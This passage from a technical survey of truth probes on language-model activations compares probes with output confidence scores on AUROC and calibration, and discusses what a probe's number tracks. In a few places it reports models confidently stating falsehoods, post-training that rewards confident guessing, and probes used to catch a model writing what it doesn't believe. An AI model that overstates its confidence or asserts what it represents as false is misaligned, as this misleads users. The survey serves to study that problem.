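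He also sampled eight more answers to each question and called an answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of these confident answers were wrong. The table gives AUROCs for FinQA.

| Model | Answers | Best single output score | Trained combination | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | all | 0.692 | 0.705 | 0.786 |
| | confident | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.766 |
| | unsure | 0.669 | 0.655 | 0.722 |
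| Llama-3.1-8B | all | 0.705 | 0.749 | 0.764 |
| | confident | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.701 |
| | unsure | 0.680 | 0.711 | 0.730 |
| Gemma-2-9B | all | 0.657 | 0.724 | 0.776 |
| | confident | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.755 |
| | unsure | 0.651 | 0.692 | 0.715 |

Training the output scores on labels too reduced the probe's lead across all answers from 0.119 to 0.052 for Gemma and from 0.059 to 0.015 for Llama. The gap in $K$ might also shrink, but a combination of output scores that helps compare answers across questions won't necessarily help compare answers to the same question.

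Among confident answers, the probe kept a lead of 0.11 to 0.16 over the trained combination. Some of this lead comes from selecting only answers on which all samples agree, which removes much of the variation in output confidence that the output scores use to separate true answers from false ones. The comparison is still useful in practice, because a check based on outputs would tend to miss the errors among these answers.

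The probe's advantage was greatest for sign errors and for calculation errors, where the model had found the right figures but combined them wrongly. For calculation errors among Qwen's confident answers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for the trained combination.

However, much of this information was available before the model wrote anything. A probe at the last token of the prompt had AUROCs of 0.727, 0.699 and 0.715 on the confident answers. Including the answer as well raised the AUROC by about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and by almost nothing for Llama.

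On TAT-QA, a smaller set of questions about company reports, the probe and the trained combination did equally well over all answers, within statistical error, but the combination did better on unsure answers. Among confident answers, the probe had higher AUROCs than the best single output score, but with only 44 to 74 errors per model, two of the three differences could be due to chance.

### When a probe adds information

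Probes improved little on output scores that already ranked answers well. In comparisons by Villuri and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues, whenever the margin or P(True) had an AUROC above 0.9, the probe's AUROC was at most about 0.03 higher. For a capable model and ordinary questions, asking the model whether the answer is correct may therefore be enough.

A probe won't necessarily do better where output scores do poorly. On the longer ant routes, neither the probe's score nor the output's was much better than guessing, and no probe can recover an answer that the network hasn't computed. Probes are most promising when the model has some relevant information but its output is confident whether it is right or wrong, as with obscure facts and the errors in financial calculations.

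Whether probes do better also depends on how the scores are used. Someone choosing among several answers to one question needs a high $K$. The best evidence that probes have an advantage there comes from Gekhman and colleagues, who compared them with untrained output scores in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Someone deciding which answers a person should check can also use information about how hard each question is. Wang simulated a reviewer who checks the 20% of FinQA answers with the lowest scores. Using the probe, the reviewer caught 45% of Qwen's errors and 44% of Gemma's, compared with 38% for each model using the trained combination. For Llama, the reviewer caught 38% with either method.

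Sampling more answers can also make up for not having access to activations. Over all FinQA answers, the share of eight further samples that agreed with Llama's answer had an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.764 for the probe. For Qwen, whose samples often agreed on a wrong answer, this share had an AUROC of only 0.651, compared with 0.786 for the probe. Adding the four output scores to the probe raised its AUROC on FinQA for all three models, from 0.764 to 0.792 for Llama and by 0.01 to 0.02 for the others.

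## Whether the credence is calibrated

We can read a probe's output of 0.8 as an 80% chance of truth if about 80% of the texts that get this output are true. Training with cross-entropy pushes a probe toward this calibration on texts like its training data, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the probe is calibrated. The only direct check is to label texts from the intended use and count how many of those with outputs near 0.8 are true. With 100 texts in that range, the standard error of the share that are true is about 4 percentage points.

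### Equal ranking, unequal calibration

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with a model's stated confidence. The model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained further on questions about future events, such as where a court will hold the first hearing in a terrorism case. The prompt usually includes several news articles. The model reasons, gives an answer and states a probability that the answer is right. It is told in the prompt that a form of the Brier score will determine its reward, so it does best by giving honest probabilities.

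The study sampled ten answers to each of 302 questions, 3,020 in all, and used another language model to check them against what happened. The probe used layer 21 activations from the prompt and the reasoning. For each token, it multiplied pairs of learned combinations of the activations, then averaged the products over the tokens. Its output could therefore depend on which features occur together.

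The probe and the stated confidence ranked the answers almost equally well (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758), but the probe's calibration error was about half as large (0.044 versus 0.093). The stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 but much too high above it. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those with 0.75 were right only 44% of the time.

The table gives the ECE on these questions and on questions from two news sources that were not in the training data. It also gives the ECE of two GLM models from Zhipu AI that had no special training for this task.

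| Model and questions | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, test questions | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, test questions | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, test questions | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probe had the lower error in every row, but its error of 0.140 on the Al Jazeera questions is too large to read an output of 0.8 there as an 80% chance of truth. Stated confidence also ranked those answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.587. For the GLM models, the probes also ranked answers better than stated confidence did, by about 0.1 AUROC. Part of that lead may come from reasoning that already contained a draft answer or a probability. With those cases excluded, the lead was still clear for GLM-4.5-Air but no longer statistically significant for GLM-4.7-Flash.

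The probe's design affected calibration more than ranking. Probes that took a learned weighted average over the tokens ranked the forecaster's answers about as well as the others but were persistently overconfident, even though they were trained with the same labels and loss. Sarfati and colleagues trained 756 probes, one for each combination of 36 layers, seven stopping points in the text and three designs. They seem to have chosen the best one by its results on the test questions, which would slightly overstate its performance. For the GLM models, they chose it using separate questions.

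Probes at the end of the prompt, before the forecaster had written anything, already had an AUROC of about 0.76, so much of the ranking was possible by then. Probe outputs do respond to evidence, though. When the team removed a news article from the prompt or added a misleading one, a similar probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of 1,792 cases.

### Disagreement on uncertain questions

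The idea that probes owe much of their advantage to calibration is older. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, trained linear probes on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that were already dated at the time, and compared them with the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers. Every question had two candidate answers. They came from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions people had typed into a search engine), SciQ and CREAK (true and false factual claims). The team sorted the cases in which the probe did better into three groups:

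- *Confabulation*: the model gives a wrong answer a high probability, and the probe is uncertain.
- *"Deception"*: the model gives a wrong answer a high probability, and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues took the word from earlier papers and don't claim that the models intended anything.
- *Heterogeneity*: the probe does better on some questions and the output on others.

They concluded that in many cases the probes' advantage comes from better calibration on uncertain answers, not from a larger number of confident correct ones. They don't give a percentage.

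Calibration can raise accuracy even if the probe isn't confident on any question the model got wrong. Suppose that on 100 questions the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, while the probe gives "no" a credence of 0.55. If the probe is calibrated, "no" is right 55 times, so the probe gets ten more answers right than the model does.

"Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. The output scores on CREAK were right 50% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the results. On SciQ, GPT-J's outputs were right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%. A weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so each contained information that the other lacked.

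Only the probes were trained with labels. When the team also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

### Tokens, options and claims

Reports that language models are "well calibrated" can refer to the probabilities of different kinds of events. A next-token probability of 0.7 is calibrated if that token comes next in 70% of similar texts, even if those texts are fiction. In a multiple-choice exam, the next token can be a letter that stands for a whole answer, so token calibration extends to the correctness of the options as long as the texts the model learned from usually give the right letter. When the model answers in its own words, one has to ask it how likely the finished claim is to be true, or add up the probabilities of the different ways to phrase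 that claim.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested each of these on Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt labeled the answer options with letters, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, including TruthfulQA. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. A model can compare three listed answers without having a good estimate of whether any of them is right.

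They then asked the models whether individual answers were true, using the correct option and one random incorrect option for each question. The 52-billion-parameter model's P(True) was well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 1. For answers the model had generated itself, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5 when the prompt contained no worked examples. With 20 examples it became reasonably calibrated, though the examples did little to improve the AUROC.

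Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration at the level of meaning. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence in that answer. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and math, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, and size made little difference.

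Their explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on its favorite answer to certain questions, in all phrasings, but the text gives that answer only 60% of the time. Scaling the phrasings down to a total of 60%, and everything else up to 40%, would lower the average loss per question by

$$0.6 \log \frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \log \frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

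Training should make an improvement this simple if the network can predict, at the start of an answer, how likely the answer is to have each meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a network is calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains. They assume that training makes these improvements, and their experiments support the assumption. The argument is about agreement with the answers in the text, so it supports calibration about truth only where those answers are true.

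Chains of reasoning break the condition, because a model usually can't predict its answer to a hard math problem before working through it. Base models that reasoned were underconfident on math. For example, if 55% of the chains reach the most common answer and that answer is right 95% of the time, the confidence is 0.55 when it should be 0.95.

### What post-training changes

Post-training usually makes output probabilities too extreme. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained with cross-entropy, were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on preferences between responses was much worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that post-training raised the ECE on 22,267 factual questions from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The post-trained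 models often gave invented facts about obscure subjects probabilities of 0.95 or more, where the base models had given low ones.

Models' overconfidence likely has several causes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score responses during post-training, give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score of zero as a wrong answer. Developers who optimize for these benchmarks therefore reward guessing.

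Fine-tuning with cross-entropy can reverse the damage that reinforcement learning does to calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with Qwen3 models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning them this way lowered their average expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.034, while further reinforcement learning left it at 0.135. For the open-ended tasks, the fine-tuning data were correct solutions the models had generated themselves.

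A probe avoids these distortions because researchers fit it after post-training, using labels marking which answers are right. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a linear probe applied to activations just before the answer was far better calibrated than stated confidence for two families of reasoning models on four sets of factual questions. Fine-tuning the models to state the probe's number then gave users better calibrated confidence without access to activations. Neither the probe nor the fine-tuned models detected wrong answers that the model gave consistently.

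Claims about calibration sometimes rest on the wrong measure. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the information in activations as "well-calibrated" because a linear probe's output has a correlation of 0.80 with the share of sampled answers that are correct. But correlation, like AUROC, would stay the same if every output were halved, even though halving the outputs would change their calibration.

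### Repairing a score

Anyone with labeled answers can recalibrate a score, whether it comes from activations or outputs. The usual methods work on the log odds $z = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$. *Temperature scaling* divides them by a fitted number $T$, while *Platt scaling* fits a multiplier and a constant:

$$p' = \sigma(z/T) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p' = \sigma(az + b)$$

Kadavath and colleagues found that, on three sets of questions, a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of a model trained on human preferences. With two options, this temperature turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.76.

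A temperature of about 3 would bring the forecaster's stated 0.93 down to the correct 0.70. But no temperature can turn 0.75 into 0.44, because dividing the logit by a positive number never moves a probability across 0.5. Platt scaling can match both points, with $a = 0.73$ and $b = -1.04$, but it would then turn a stated 0.30 into 0.16, although the stated probabilities in that range were already nearly right. *Isotonic regression* can fit all three, because it fits any curve that never falls. It needs more labels than a method with one or two parameters, and it can give neighboring scores the same value, which may change the AUROC a little.

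Villuri and colleagues used a fitted threshold for a model that always answered YES. Such a threshold corrects the yes-or-no decision but doesn't produce a probability.

These methods barely affect ranking, so the forecaster's stated confidence could keep its AUROC of about 0.758 and lose most of its calibration error. Sarfati and colleagues didn't try this on the forecasting questions, so their result shows only that the probe is better calibrated than stated confidence that hasn't been recalibrated. They did recalibrate output scores in a test on 580 answers to competition math problems, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidences. The recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125 and the probe 0.143, though the probe ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best output score. This comparison of calibration apparently favors the output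 scores, because the probe wasn't recalibrated.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. Their scores estimate, before the model answers a question, what share of its answers will be correct. They adapted P(True) and stated confidence to make this estimate and applied isotonic regression to both. They measured each score's error as its average squared difference from the share of 100 sampled answers that were correct. The table shows on how many of the seven datasets the linear probe had a lower error than both output scores.

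| Model | Before repair of the outputs | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 0 |

Recalibration greatly reduced the error in some cases. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, isotonic regression cut the error of Qwen3-8B's P(True) from 0.601 to 0.028, slightly below the probe's 0.031. But the probe still did better in 12 of the 21 comparisons after recalibration, so labels alone don't explain its advantage for the two smaller models. For gpt-oss-20b, asking the model for a probability worked better. These results are for scores on questions, and the comparison might differ for scores on finished answers.

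Probes can benefit from recalibration too. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), recalibration reduced the ECE of a linear probe from 0.141 to 0.072 and that of a probe with hidden layers from 0.125 to 0.039. Before recalibration, the frequency of the model's answer among repeated samples had an ECE of 0.130, about the same as the probes. Afterward, the linear probe had the best Brier score, but it was only slightly better than that of a measure computed from outputs.

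### When the share of true answers changes

Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of true and false texts, and users then apply them where the balance is different. Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let $\pi$ be the share of true texts in the training data. For a text with activation $h$,

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid h)}{P(\text{false} \mid h)} = \frac{P(h \mid \text{true})}{P(h \mid \text{false})} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

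If true texts still produce the same activations as before, and so do false ones, only the last factor changes when the share becomes $\pi'$. A calibrated output $p$ should therefore become $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If a probe trained on half true and half false texts outputs 0.8, the odds that the text is true are 4 to 1. If only 10% of the new texts are true, correcting for that base rate multiplies the odds by 1/9, which gives 4/9, or a probability of about 0.31.

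If an output of 0.8 is calibrated on balanced data, true texts get it four times as often as false ones, for instance 4% of true texts and 1% of false ones. If 100 of 1,000 new texts are true, four true texts and nine false ones get 0.8, so 4/13 of the texts with that output, or about 31%, are true.

The correction subtracts the same amount, here log 9 (about 2.2), from every text's log odds, so it can't change the ranking. It also undoes the effect of the balanced weights in Wang's probes. The new share is usually estimated from a random sample of labeled answers. If 10 out of 100 are true, the estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Shares of 7% and 13% would turn the 0.8 into 0.23 and 0.37.

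The formula fails when the texts themselves change. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's probes classified too many of a model's own sentences as true, and the formula couldn't have corrected this. About half of the sentences were true both in training and in that test, so the correction would have left an output of 0.8 almost unchanged. The false sentences had become more convincing, and detecting that requires new labels. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers can also make a score too high.

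An overall calibration figure can hide differences between kinds of questions. If a probe gives 0.8 to easy and hard questions alike, and is right on 90% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, it will look perfectly calibrated on an equal mix. Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in systems that work through tasks of up to 50 steps, where averaging over all the steps hid overconfidence late in the task.

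Calibration is often the first property to fail on a new task. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found the same with a classifier that estimates from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. They trained it, along with the whole network, on TriviaQA, where it was very well calibrated. On arithmetic it had an AUROC of 0.928 but a Brier score of 0.194, not much better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training data cut the arithmetic Brier score to 0.042. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems that was in neither training set, the broader training improved calibration, but the classifier went from underconfident to overconfident.

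## What the classifier's number tracks

A probe's output correlates with the labels in its training data, but so do many properties of the texts besides truth. A probe that detects one of these properties may classify the labeled texts as well as a probe that detects truth. Telling the two probes apart requires texts on which their outputs would differ. The table gives one such text for each alternative property.

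| The number might track | Test text | Output in that case | Output if it tracks truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's belief | A writer's birth year that the model learned wrongly | high | low |
| The plausibility of the wording | "Paris is not a fish" | low | high |
| What most people would say | "Humans have exactly five senses" | high | low |
| The model's certainty | "Madrid is the capital of Japan", supplied by a user | high | low |
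| Resemblance to the training examples | "Rome is not the capital of France" | low | high |

A probe trained on a model's own answers may well track certainty instead of truth, because models are more often right when they are sure. But a model is also sure that Madrid isn't the capital of Japan, so a probe for certainty would give the false sentence "Madrid is the capital of Japan" a high number. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences would misjudge the true sentence "Rome isn't the capital of France", because it looks so much like the false sentence "Rome is the capital of France".

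### Truth and belief

No probe can reliably pass the test with the birth year. A probe can use only what the network computed, and if the network processes the wrong year like any other fact it has learned, the probe has no information that the year is wrong.

A classifier can track the truth about common misconceptions without tracking what the model believes, because misconceptions resemble one another in ways it can learn. On TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, Cho and colleagues' probe ranked answers well, while P(True) did no better than guessing. One explanation is that the model represents the myths as false even though its outputs present them as true, which would make the probe the better guide to what the model believes. But the probe may instead have learned from its labels which sorts of claims tend to be myths, in which case its scores would be accurate on these questions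 because they depart from the model's belief.

### What accuracy on labeled sentences can establish

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that accuracy on labeled sentences can't settle what a probe has found. Their argument about truth goes roughly like this:

1. A probe learns to predict labels, which match the truth only where the people who assigned them were right.
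2. People can confidently label only sentences that are clear and easy to check. They have to leave out "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices".
3. Among the sentences that remain, truth nearly coincides with other properties, such as being true and free of negation, being true and easy to verify online, or being commonly believed.
4. A probe that detects any of these properties will be about as accurate on those sentences as a probe that detects truth.
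5. High accuracy therefore doesn't establish that a probe will work on sentences whose truth nobody knows, which is where people most want to use it.

Wrong labels make the problem worse. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes the sentence "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch". Levinstein and Herrmann point out that this isn't clearly true. If the sentence is labeled "true", a probe that detects common belief would be marked correct on it, but a probe that detects truth might be marked wrong.

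The same worry applies to any classifier. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them. They expect a truth classifier to be harder to fix, because photographs of cows on sand can correct the image classifier, but nobody can supply reliable labels for claims that people can't check.

More varied training data helps rule out rival properties that the classifier might track instead of truth. Adding negated sentences rules out "true and free of negation", and adding myths rules out "commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann accept this, but expect some rivals to remain whatever sentences people label. They are probably right, though how much this matters depends on the use. A pharmacist loses nothing if the classifier tracks "true and easy to verify online" instead of "true", as long as the two agree on every claim the pharmacist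 will check.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that a probe's output may not represent what the language model believes, even when it is accurate. Training penalizes the probe for wrong outputs but doesn't change the language model, so the probe learns to use the activations in whatever way best predicts the labels. They imagine someone who forecasts stock prices from the tips of an uncle who is wrong 80% of the time. When the uncle says that a stock will rise, the forecaster should be 80% confident that it won't. These forecasts are calibrated and depend entirely on the uncle's tips, but they are the opposite of what he believes, and he doesn't use them when he trades.

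They therefore turn to three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy shows that the activations carry information about the property, but not whether the model uses that information.

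This argument about belief matters mainly to someone who wants to catch a model writing what it doesn't believe. For checking facts, a classifier score that is consistently reversed is as useful as a correct one, because the user can flip it.

There may also be no beliefs to find. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that language models, which they called "stochastic parrots", stitch word sequences together without any reference to meaning. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text, so training to predict the next token could produce beliefs. They leave the question of whether it has done so to experiments.

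### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested two kinds of probe on LLaMA-30B, a model Meta released in 2023. One was Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on affirmative sentences about several subjects and tested it on another subject, and then on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In a further test, they added the affirmative sentences about the tested subject to the training data, along with negated sentences about a different subject. The table gives the accuracy at three of the model's 60 layers. Guessing gives about 50%.

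| Test sentences | Training sentences | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Affirmative, other subjects | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, other subjects | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts | All affirmative, plus negated sentences about companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | Affirmative, other subjects | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
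| Negated companies | Affirmative, other subjects | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies | All affirmative, plus negated facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would get a negated sentence wrong whenever it got the affirmative one right. At layer 60, it would classify only about 17% of the negated facts correctly. The actual probe classified 40.8% correctly, which is between that and the 82.6% expected from a probe that handled negation perfectly.

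A formula that Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 suggests why accuracy can fall below chance. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, use it for one of their probes. After one subtracts the average activation for the subject, the activation of a statement is approximately

$$h = \tau\, t_G + \tau\, p\, t_P$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ indicates truth in both kinds of statement, while $t_P$ reverses its meaning under negation.

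Suppose $t_G$ is (1, 0) and $t_P$ is (0, 1.2). True affirmative statements then have the activation (1, 1.2) and false ones (−1, −1.2). A probe trained only on these statements takes its direction from the difference between their averages, which is a multiple of (1, 1.2). A true negated statement has the activation (1, −1.2), so its score along (1, 1.2) is 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, and the probe classifies it as false. If the training data has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the second component cancels out and the probe's direction is (1, 0), which classifies every statement correctly.

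In this model, adding a few negated examples to the training data isn't enough to correct the errors on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated sentences about companies to roughly 16,000 affirmative ones. With negated sentences making up about 3% of the data, the difference of averages would be a multiple of (1, 1.12), and a classifier using that direction would still get every negated statement wrong. Their neural network could learn more complicated rules, so this calculation is only a plausible explanation for why the extra training helped so little.

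Haller and colleagues reply more directly. They trained new probes on negated statements, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B, and separated true from false about as well as they had with the original statements. They conclude that the earlier failure came from the probe, since the model's activations still contained the information. Because they trained a separate probe for each version of the text, the two probes may have used different directions. A user who needs one probe for both kinds of sentence should train it on both.

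### Are the numbers coherent?

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards for a belief representation. It should be right about things the model has had a chance to learn (accuracy), follow the rules of logic and probability (coherence), meet these standards across different subjects (uniformity), and influence what the model does (use).

Coherence requires that credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1. Suppose a probe gives 0.8 to "Darwin wrote the book" and 0.4 to "Darwin didn't write the book". Someone who bought a bet on each claim at these prices would pay 1.20 for a pair that returns exactly 1, losing 0.20 whether or not Darwin wrote the book.

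Levinstein and Herrmann's results suggest that supervised probes can fail this test badly. A probe that is right about a sentence and wrong about its negation has either accepted both or rejected both. The layer-60 probes were 82.6% accurate on all the facts and 40.8% accurate on the negations. If they were also 82.6% accurate on the affirmative halves of the pairs, they accepted both sentences or rejected both in at least 42% of pairs. These accuracies don't show how far the sums were from 1, because outputs of 0.51 and 0.51 count the same as 0.95 and 0.95.

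Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS, a probe that learns without labels to make its outputs for a sentence and its negation sum to 1. The sums typically differed from 1 by only 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the layer, but the probe's accuracy was just 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At layer 60, its average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, although only about half of each were true. The probe had mostly learned to detect negation, even though they had normalized the activations to prevent this.

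Coherence about negation is therefore no evidence of truth by itself, and they give a general reason. Let $C$ be any other property of a claim $x$, such as being commonly believed. For every probability function,

$$\Pr(x \wedge C) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg C) = 1$$

Suppose a claim has a 0.9 chance of being true and a 0.6 chance of being both true and commonly believed. A probe that gives the claim 0.6 and its negation 0.4 is as coherent as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Checking whether the probe obeys the other laws of probability would rule out some of the properties it might track instead of truth, but Levinstein and Herrmann expect many to remain.

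Combining a probe's outputs for a statement and its negation, as CCS does, would make any probe coherent about negation. But the average hides disagreement between the two outputs, which is a useful warning that wording affects the probe.

Conjunctions provide another test. If $a$ and $b$ are the credences in two claims, the credence $c$ in both together has to satisfy

$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \;\le\; c \;\le\; \min(a, b)$$

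A probe that gives 0.8 to one claim and 0.7 to another should give their conjunction a score between 0.5 and 0.7. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If both claims are true and the probe gives their conjunction 0.9, all three scores are on the correct side of 0.5, but the conjunction scores higher than either claim.

Long and colleagues came closest to running this test. They trained probes on affirmative and negated statements, then applied them to conjunctions and disjunctions, and the probes still worked to some extent. But they measured how accurately the probes predicted the model's instructed answers, so it is unknown how often a conjunction scored higher than one of its parts.

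The models' answers give some reason for doubt. With a neutral prompt, Llama 3.1 8B judged 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly and 93% of conjunctions, but only 53% of disjunctions. Anyone who accepts a claim should also accept any "or" statement that includes it, so many of these verdicts must conflict, unless the model reads "or" as ruling out both. A probe's scores could still be more coherent than the answers, but that would need testing.

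### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Marks and Tegmark changed a model's verdicts by adding a probe's direction to the model's activations, which is evidence for the use condition. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* reports a broader test on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each input is the beginning of a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in". If a probe's direction represents truth, adding it to the activation of the last token should make the correct continuation, "Latvia", more likely, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

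Adding or subtracting the direction may change all of the model's probabilities, so the test compares the correct continuation with a random one of the same length. Suppose the log probability of "Latvia" is 0.9 higher after adding the direction than after subtracting it, and the log probability of the random continuation is 0.6 higher. The effect specific to the correct answer is then 0.3. Dividing this effect by the remaining variation in the measurements makes results comparable across models.

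The average effect was 0.44 for the paper's own probe, 0.41 for the probe of Bürger and colleagues, and 0.16 for a difference of means. These are absolute values, so an effect in the wrong direction counts as much as one in the right direction. Bürger and colleagues' probe had the second-largest effect but classified statements less reliably, especially on new subjects. As in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, a direction could influence the model's answers without measuring truth well.

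In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) used interventions to investigate where a model's uncertainty comes from. For each question, they sampled 32 answers and trained a linear probe to predict the share that were correct. The probe used the last layer's activation at the end of the question, before the model answered. They then checked whether the parts of the network that produce the answer also determine the probe's output.

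In one method, *causal tracing*, researchers erase the name in a question such as "What is the official language of Prince Edward Island?" This usually lowers both the probability of the correct answer and the probe's output. They then restore one activation at a time from the original run and measure how much each number recovers. If erasing the name lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.1, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.5, the probability has recovered half of its loss. If the same parts of the network produce both numbers, a probe output that had fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 should also recover halfway, to 0.5.

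Teplica and colleagues ran this test on eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. In most cases, the recovery of the probe's output explained more than 60% of the variation in the probability of the correct answer. They also removed whole attention and feedforward steps, one at a time. Removals that hurt accuracy also tended to change the probe's output. This relationship was statistically significant for 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but it was weaker than in the first test, explaining a median of 33% of the variation.

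Some overlap is unavoidable because the probe reads the last layer, which the network also uses to compute its answer. Still, the results fit the idea that the probe detects how well the model's recall is working, with no separate mechanism for judging it. Teplica and colleagues also suggest that when the probe is confidently wrong, it may be following the computation of the model's most probable answer, which is incorrect. The probe's number would then measure the model's certainty. The experiments don't show whether this also applies to probes that use the finished answer.

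### Familiar and unfamiliar wording

A number that tracks truth should stay the same when only the wording of a claim changes. Haller and colleagues tested a weaker requirement, that some probe can still separate true statements from false ones after the change. For each kind of change that made P(True) less reliable (typos, unusual word order, translation), they trained and tested new probes on the altered statements. A decline in probe performance therefore can't come merely from using a probe trained on the original wording.

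The study measured how unfamiliar each version was by its average perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. It checked this measure using OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public, and found that statements with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in that data. In total, the study trained over 2,000 probes on ten models and four datasets.

AUROC generally fell as perplexity rose. On Azaria and Mitchell's sentences with Llama 3.1 8B, it fell fastest for P(True), with a slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 for a linear probe and −0.46 for a probe with hidden layers. A probe's lead over P(True) may therefore be larger on unusual text than on clean benchmark sentences.

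Larger models weren't necessarily more robust. For the probe with hidden layers, the slope was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B. Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardized, but a slope between two fully standardized variables can't be below −1, so the figures are safer for ranking models than for measuring how much worse the probes became.

Even questions that a model normally answers correctly became harder to classify after these changes. The signal was fairly stable for sociology and marketing, but weakened quickly for high school world history, where the questions are often long. Translation barely changed perplexity but reduced AUROC the most, so unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the drop.

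Haller and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the models' knowledge is tied to particular wordings. A simpler explanation for some of the decline is that the altered text may no longer make the same claim. A typo in a name can change which person a sentence is about, and a machine translation can contain errors. But rearranging the words also lowered AUROC, and that shouldn't remove the claim. The results are good evidence that the signal depends on how familiar the text is to the language model, which is different from how closely the text resembles the probe's training examples.

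Both problems usually affect a probe at once, because users rarely train a new one for every style of text. Haller and colleagues cite several studies in which truth probes failed on datasets or tasks outside their training data, though some probes worked on new tasks that required similar skills. These failures are a problem for the uniformity standard.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

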